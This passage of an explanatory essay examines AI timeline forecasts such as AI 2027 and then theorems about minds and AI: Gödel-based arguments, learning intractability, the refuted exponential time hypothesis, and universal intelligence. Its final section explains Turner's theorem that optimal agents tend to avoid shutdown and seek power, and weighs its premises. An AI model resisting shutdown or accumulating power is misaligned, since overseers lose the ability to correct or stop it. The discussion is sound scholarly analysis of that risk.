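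Other well-informed people have made errors in the same direction. Ajeya Cotra decided within weeks that her January 2026 forecast for time horizons was much too low. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who studies AI risk, had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Kokotajlo had given only about a 4 per cent chance to an acceleration like the one METR reported. One such surprise does not make him a bad forecaster, because events with a probability of 4 per cent should happen one time in 25. Judging his probabilities requires looking at all his forecasts, not just the memorable ones.

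Kokotajlo's reputation owes much to *What 2026 Looks Like*, a story about the coming years that he published in 2021. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who helped write AI 2027, calls the story a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the next four years. That is impressive for a forecast made before ChatGPT, but the judgment is a colleague's, and the story can't be given a Brier score because it didn't include probabilities.

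The AI Futures Project grades AI 2027 by comparing the pace of events with the scenario's. It estimated that events were moving at roughly 65 per cent of the scenario's pace in early 2026 and at 70 to 90 per cent in the summer. In November, Lifland calculated from METR's study that the speed-up of research was five months ahead of the scenario. Naam concludes the opposite in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, because in OpenAI's internal data the 80% time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than in AI 2027. Both can be right, because they compare the scenario with different quantities, and AI 2027 did not specify beforehand which one it should be judged by.

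Forecasts of a date are harder to score than forecasts of a medal. Suppose one person gives superhuman coders a 25 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and another gives 40 per cent. If the coders arrive by then, the squared errors of the two forecasts are 0.56 and 0.36. If they don't, the errors are 0.06 and 0.16. Either result is very weak evidence about whose method is sound, because it comes from a single event. The group has also changed its main milestone from superhuman coder to automated coder to superhuman AI researcher, so its dates don't form a single series. And since the summer of 2026, the group has assumed in its forecasts that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so a missed date won't count against the forecasts if companies or governments slow development.

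### Disagreements that someone could settle

The best argument for explicit models is that other people can examine how they work, which they can't do with a hunch that AI will take over programming in 2028. titotal could calculate when AI 2027's curve would become infinite because its authors had stated exactly how the doubling time shrinks, and could find the unused RE-Bench fit because they had published their code.

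A simpler model of uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, from the group's summer update shows how useful this can be. Uplift is 1 with no help from AI, so the model assumes that the excess over 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's central estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of five months for the excess, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The excess must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

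Kokotajlo was struck that this method gave much the same date as two others, which used time horizons and company revenue. The agreement is weaker support than it seems, because he chose the parameters for all three and already had a date in mind. The group says it may have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views.

The model is more helpful for finding out why people disagree. Anthropic's staff estimated their uplift at about 4 in an April survey, which shortens the wait to 13 months. A METR study of programmers found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, although METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. With 1.04, the wait is 44 months. Someone who expects automated coders in a little over a year and someone who expects them in nearly four may therefore disagree only about how much AI helps programmers now. Researchers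 can measure that by giving AI tools to only some programmers and timing everyone's work.

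## Whether theorems about idealised minds settle claims about real ones

A model that forecasts AI timelines can give the wrong date even if its code has no bugs. A theorem offers more certainty, because its conclusion must be true if its premises are. People have used theorems to argue that minds are not machines, that AI cannot learn to behave like a person, and that advanced AI will seek power. But each of these arguments, like the unfolding argument against integrated information theory, needs a premise that links the mathematics to real brains or computers.

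### Gödel's theorem and the mind

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved a theorem about formal systems, which consist of axioms and exact rules for deriving further statements. For any such system F that includes simple arithmetic, he constructed a sentence G that amounts to "G cannot be proved in F". If F proved G, it could also prove that G is provable in F, which contradicts G. A consistent system never proves both a statement and its denial, so if F is consistent, it cannot prove G, and G is therefore true.

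The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961) that Gödel's theorem makes minds essentially different from machines. He assumed that every machine is a physical version of some formal system, so any consistent machine that can do arithmetic would have a sentence that it cannot prove but that people can see is true. Lucas later explained that he chose Gödel's theorem over one by Alan Turing, which is easier to prove and applies to machines directly, because Gödel's shows that the sentence is true as well as unprovable. He thought questions of truth had more bearing on the mind. The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in two popular books, in 1989 and 1994, and concluded that the brain must rely on physics that no computer can simulate.

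The philosopher Hilary Putnam had already made the main objection in 1960. People can see only that if F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove this conditional too. To assert G itself, a person has to know that F is consistent. If F captured everything a human mathematician could ever prove, it would be extremely complicated, and nobody has an obvious way to check its consistency. Experts have missed contradictions even in short lists of axioms. In 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to the logician Gottlob Frege that the system on which Frege had based arithmetic contained one.

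The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* quotes Lucas's later description of his argument as "a schema for constructing a disproof". An opponent who claims that the mind is a machine has to say which machine and vouch for its consistency, and Lucas then produces its Gödel sentence. This works against an opponent who does both, but not against someone who claims only that the mind is some machine whose program nobody knows.

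The linking premise is also doubtful. A computer follows its program exactly, but the statements it prints need not be consistent. Nguyen mentions that AI systems able to solve research-level mathematics problems have also asserted that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Gödel's theorem places no limit on a machine that makes mistakes, and people make mistakes too. Lucas thought people differ from inconsistent machines because people withdraw a claim when they notice a contradiction, but a program can also do that.

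The theorem does establish something about minds, though less than Lucas wanted. People may still be machines, but if they are consistent ones, there is a limit to what they can prove. Suppose that F proves exactly the arithmetical statements that a certain person could ever prove. Gödel also showed that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, so if F is consistent, this person could never prove that it is.

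### Learning to behave like a person

In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* (2024), Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues present a proof that creating systems with human-like cognition is computationally intractable. They conclude that any AI systems built in the near future are "at best decoys".

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can use any learning method and can draw as many examples of human behaviour as she has time for. Each example pairs a situation s with something a person did in it. She has to find a program A, no longer than a given length, that responds in a human-like way slightly more often than chance:

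Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

B is the set of possible behaviours, B_s contains those that would be human-like in situation s, and n is the size of the situation's description. If there are two possible behaviours and one is human-like, random guessing succeeds half the time. The required margin over random guessing, ε(n), may shrink as n grows. If it is 1/n², for example, a success rate of 50.01 per cent would be enough when n = 100.

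The proof starts from another problem, which gives examples of bit strings, each labelled 0 or 1. Either some short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than chance, and the task is to find out which. Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this problem is NP-hard, like the travelling-salesperson problem. If Ingenia had a fast learning method, she could run it on the examples and test the resulting program on new ones. A score clearly above chance would mean that a good program exists. Her method would therefore solve Hirahara's problem, so learning human-like behaviour must be at least as hard.

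In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Michael Guerzhoy (2024) disputes the last step. He points out that the examples come from people in the informal argument, but in the proof they can come from any source that a fast program could imitate, including one that scrambles its answers with a cryptographic code. The theorem therefore implies that every fast learning method fails on some source, but not that human behaviour is such a source.

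Replacing "human behaviour" in the proof with "the correct labels for photographs in the ImageNet collection" does not change the mathematics. The same reasoning would then show that no computer can learn to label those photographs, but neural networks have labelled them well since 2012. It would also show that no computer can learn to tell dark images from bright ones.

Van Rooij and colleagues argue that Ingenia's ideal conditions make their result a lower bound, since a real engineer would find the task harder. Guerzhoy answers that these conditions make her task easier in some ways but may make it harder in another, because they replace people with an arbitrary source. Human behaviour is highly structured. A record of people's chess moves, for example, reflects the rules of chess.

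Guerzhoy doubts that people can carry out any algorithm in their heads. If they could, some of their behaviour would have to be unlearnable, and someone might use that to try to repair the proof. People use pen and paper for long calculations, and learning may become much easier if the examples include the written steps. Leaving out information can make behaviour unpredictable. For example, nobody could learn to predict messages that a person encrypts with a secret random key, but that has little to do with whether a machine can think like a person.

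Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable, and the theorem cannot settle that either way. Centaur provides some evidence that it is, having predicted people's choices in psychological experiments well above chance, the standard Ingenia has to meet. This does not contradict the theorem, even if one applies it to people, because the theorem is about how the resources needed for learning grow as situations get larger, and Centaur's experiments cover a narrow range of small ones. But Centaur's success does count against any reading on which learning from human data is hopeless from the start.

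The theorem is more convincing as a refutation of a claim about learning in general. If the complexity assumption behind the proof is true, nobody can build a fast method that learns, from examples alone, everything that a short, fast program can do. Every successful method must therefore rely on some structure in its subject. Guerzhoy's example is the convolutional network, whose design suits natural images. Neerlandistiek's (2024) report on a talk by van Rooij includes a similar qualification, describing learning as NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". The open question is which additional assumptions are true of people. Van Rooij and Baggio also used an intractability result to look for a restriction missing from their foraging theory.

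### A hypothesis that failed

An NP-hard problem is intractable only if P ≠ NP, that is, if some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. Because Ingenia draws random examples, the argument needs a slightly stronger assumption, that even fast methods using random numbers cannot solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Nobody has proved or refuted either assumption. The main reason to believe them is that decades of searching have not produced a fast method for any NP-hard problem.

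The exponential time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, had support of the same kind. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false to n variables meets every condition in a list. Each condition involves at most three variables, as in "x is true or y is false or z is true". There are 2ⁿ assignments, but researchers had found methods that take about 2^(cn) steps for some c below 1. The hypothesis was that c cannot be brought arbitrarily close to zero.

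On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published refutations of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) that their AI models had found. Aaronson (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly exp(n/√log n). The exponent grows more slowly than n, which is enough to refute ETH. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) describes a simpler proof that followed within about a month.

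The theorem completely refutes a claim of impossibility without any measurement, because the hypothesis was about mathematical objects. Its consequences for actual computers are a separate question. Halving the factor 1/√log n requires raising n to the fourth power, for example from a thousand variables to a trillion. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that no algorithm of the type it studies would beat the older methods on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. That number has about 1,800 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80.

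The refutation matters more for other theorems. Researchers had proved hundreds or even thousands of results of the form "if the exponential time hypothesis is true, this problem takes at least a certain amount of time to solve". These conditional statements are still correct, but they no longer give any reason to believe the problems take that long.

Many of the results may survive in a weaker form. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose relying on the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which dates from 1990. They prove it equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε above zero, which would rule out even an algorithm that takes 2^(n^0.99) steps. The new algorithms are too slow to contradict the hypothesis.

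Suppose a fast procedure turns a 3-SAT formula of size s into a scheduling problem of size s². An algorithm that solved scheduling problems of size N in 2^(N^0.4) steps would then solve the formula in 2^(s^0.8) steps, which would contradict the Satisfiability Hypothesis. A researcher can therefore often keep the old procedure and draw a slightly weaker conclusion from it, though this conclusion also depends on an unproved hypothesis.

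The proof by van Rooij and colleagues does not use the exponential time hypothesis, and the new algorithms leave P versus NP open because their running time still grows faster than any fixed power of n. But experts had built on the hypothesis for more than 25 years before it was refuted, so their confidence in P ≠ NP is not proof. Not all of them had been confident in the hypothesis, though. Ryan Williams of MIT had publicly doubted it, and says in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) that he felt vindicated.

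### A formula for intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to define intelligence itself mathematically in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They started from the idea that an intelligent agent can achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In their measure, an agent π has the intelligence

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(ν))·V(π, ν)

The sum covers every environment ν that a computer could simulate. V(π, ν) is the total reward the agent can expect in ν, scaled between 0 and 1. K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment, so simple environments count for more. Hutter had earlier defined an ideal agent, AIXI, that gets the highest possible score, although no computer could run it exactly.

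The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, which here is set by the reference machine. Suppose one environment rewards only moving left and another rewards only moving right. If their shortest programs on one machine take 2 and 6 bits, their weights are 1/4 and 1/64. Judged on these two environments, an agent that always moves left scores 0.25 and one that always moves right scores about 0.016. On a machine where the lengths are reversed, the agents swap scores.

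For some purposes, the choice of machine hardly matters. An ideal predictor of a sequence of bits makes at most a fixed number of extra errors when the machine changes, however long the sequence is. But Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that there is no similar guarantee for agents that act. In one of their examples, the machine gives 99.9 per cent of the weight to an environment where one first action brings a reward of 1 forever and the other brings 0 forever. Every agent then scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending only on its first move.

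They also show that AIXI can behave foolishly if it uses an unsuitable reference machine to set its initial beliefs. For any simple rule, such as doing nothing, there is a machine that gives a high weight to an environment where any departure from the rule brings zero reward forever. AIXI will then follow the rule unless it already expects very little reward from doing so. Because it never breaks the rule, it never learns that the punishment is imaginary. Its score, measured with an ordinary machine, can therefore be arbitrarily close to the minimum. Conversely, there is a reference machine on which doing nothing scores almost the maximum.

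Defenders can object that such machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter agree, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. One proposal is to accept a machine only if it and a standard machine can each imitate the other using a short translation program. Someone must still choose the standard machine, and the test may not exclude the rigged ones. By Leike and Hutter's calculation, a machine that makes AIXI follow a rule until AIXI's expected reward falls to about 0.001 needs at most 10 extra bits to run the standard machine's programs. The translation program in the other direction includes a description of the rule, which is short if the rule is to do nothing.

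*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) tries to turn the formula into a practical test using a very simple reference machine. It acknowledges that the choice of machine can significantly affect the scores of limited agents, but expects that a useful test is still possible. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) raises the problem that almost all environments need programs longer than 100 bits, but an agent's score depends almost entirely on the environments that need 100 or fewer.

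The formula ranks agents less securely than the AI capability scales rank models. Replacing METR's hours with their logarithms changes the distances between models but not their order, whereas changing the formula's reference machine can reverse the order of two agents. A researcher who uses the formula to call one agent more intelligent than another has to explain why a particular machine is the right one. Leike and Hutter's theorem shows that this choice needs defending but does not justify any particular machine. Nguyen classes such formal accounts of intelligence as idealisations that researchers can study, not as foundations for the field.

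### Whether optimal agents seek power

An agent can pursue almost any goal better if nobody switches it off. Writers on AI risk had argued this informally, and critics replied that they were attributing human drives to machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned the argument into a theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

Their agent moves between a finite number of states, each with a reward, and follows an optimal policy, a rule for choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible. They define the power of a state s as the average, over many possible reward functions R, of what an optimal agent could earn from there:

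POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ)·E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the best total reward available from s, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future reward counts. Power excludes the reward of the starting state, which the agent cannot control. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. A state in which the agent can either stay or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

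The main theorem covers agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited time. Suppose such an agent can end up in one of three states: switched off, in room B or in room C. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to these states. Being switched off has the highest reward in two of them, so the agent avoids it in the other four. With 99 rooms and a different reward for every state, the agent would avoid being switched off in 99 per cent of the assignments. Turner and colleagues prove the general result by counting in this way, and conclude that optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown. In the game Pac-Man, most reward functions favour staying alive, although few resemble the game's own score.

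Applying this to a real AI system requires at least two further premises, the first being that the system acts roughly like an optimal policy for some reward function. Turner and colleagues write that even superhuman trained systems are rarely optimal, though they expect their main conclusions to generalise. They conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others.

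The second premise is that the reward function resembles a typical one in the count. Engineers do not assign rewards at random, as the paper acknowledges in a footnote. If they give the highest reward for being off after someone has pressed the off switch, they have deliberately chosen one of the rare orders. Concluding that a real system would probably resist shutdown requires knowing which goals training tends to produce, and counting the possible goals does not show this.

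Turner later warned against applying the theorem to trained systems. In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, he argued that reward adjusts a network's weights during training, and that the resulting network need not try to obtain reward. In the same year, he and Prasad Tadepalli proved a version that does not require optimal decisions. It covers decision-makers that one can redirect towards different outcomes by changing a setting. This premise is weaker, but applying the theorem to a training method still requires showing that the method satisfies the premise and that the settings it produces are not among the exceptions.

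The original theorem is a stronger argument against the claim that only a machine with a human-like wish to survive would avoid being switched off. The agent with two rooms has no such wish, only a table of rewards, yet it avoids being switched off in four of the six orders. Because the claim covers every possible machine, one such example is enough to refute it, regardless of how engineers train real machines.
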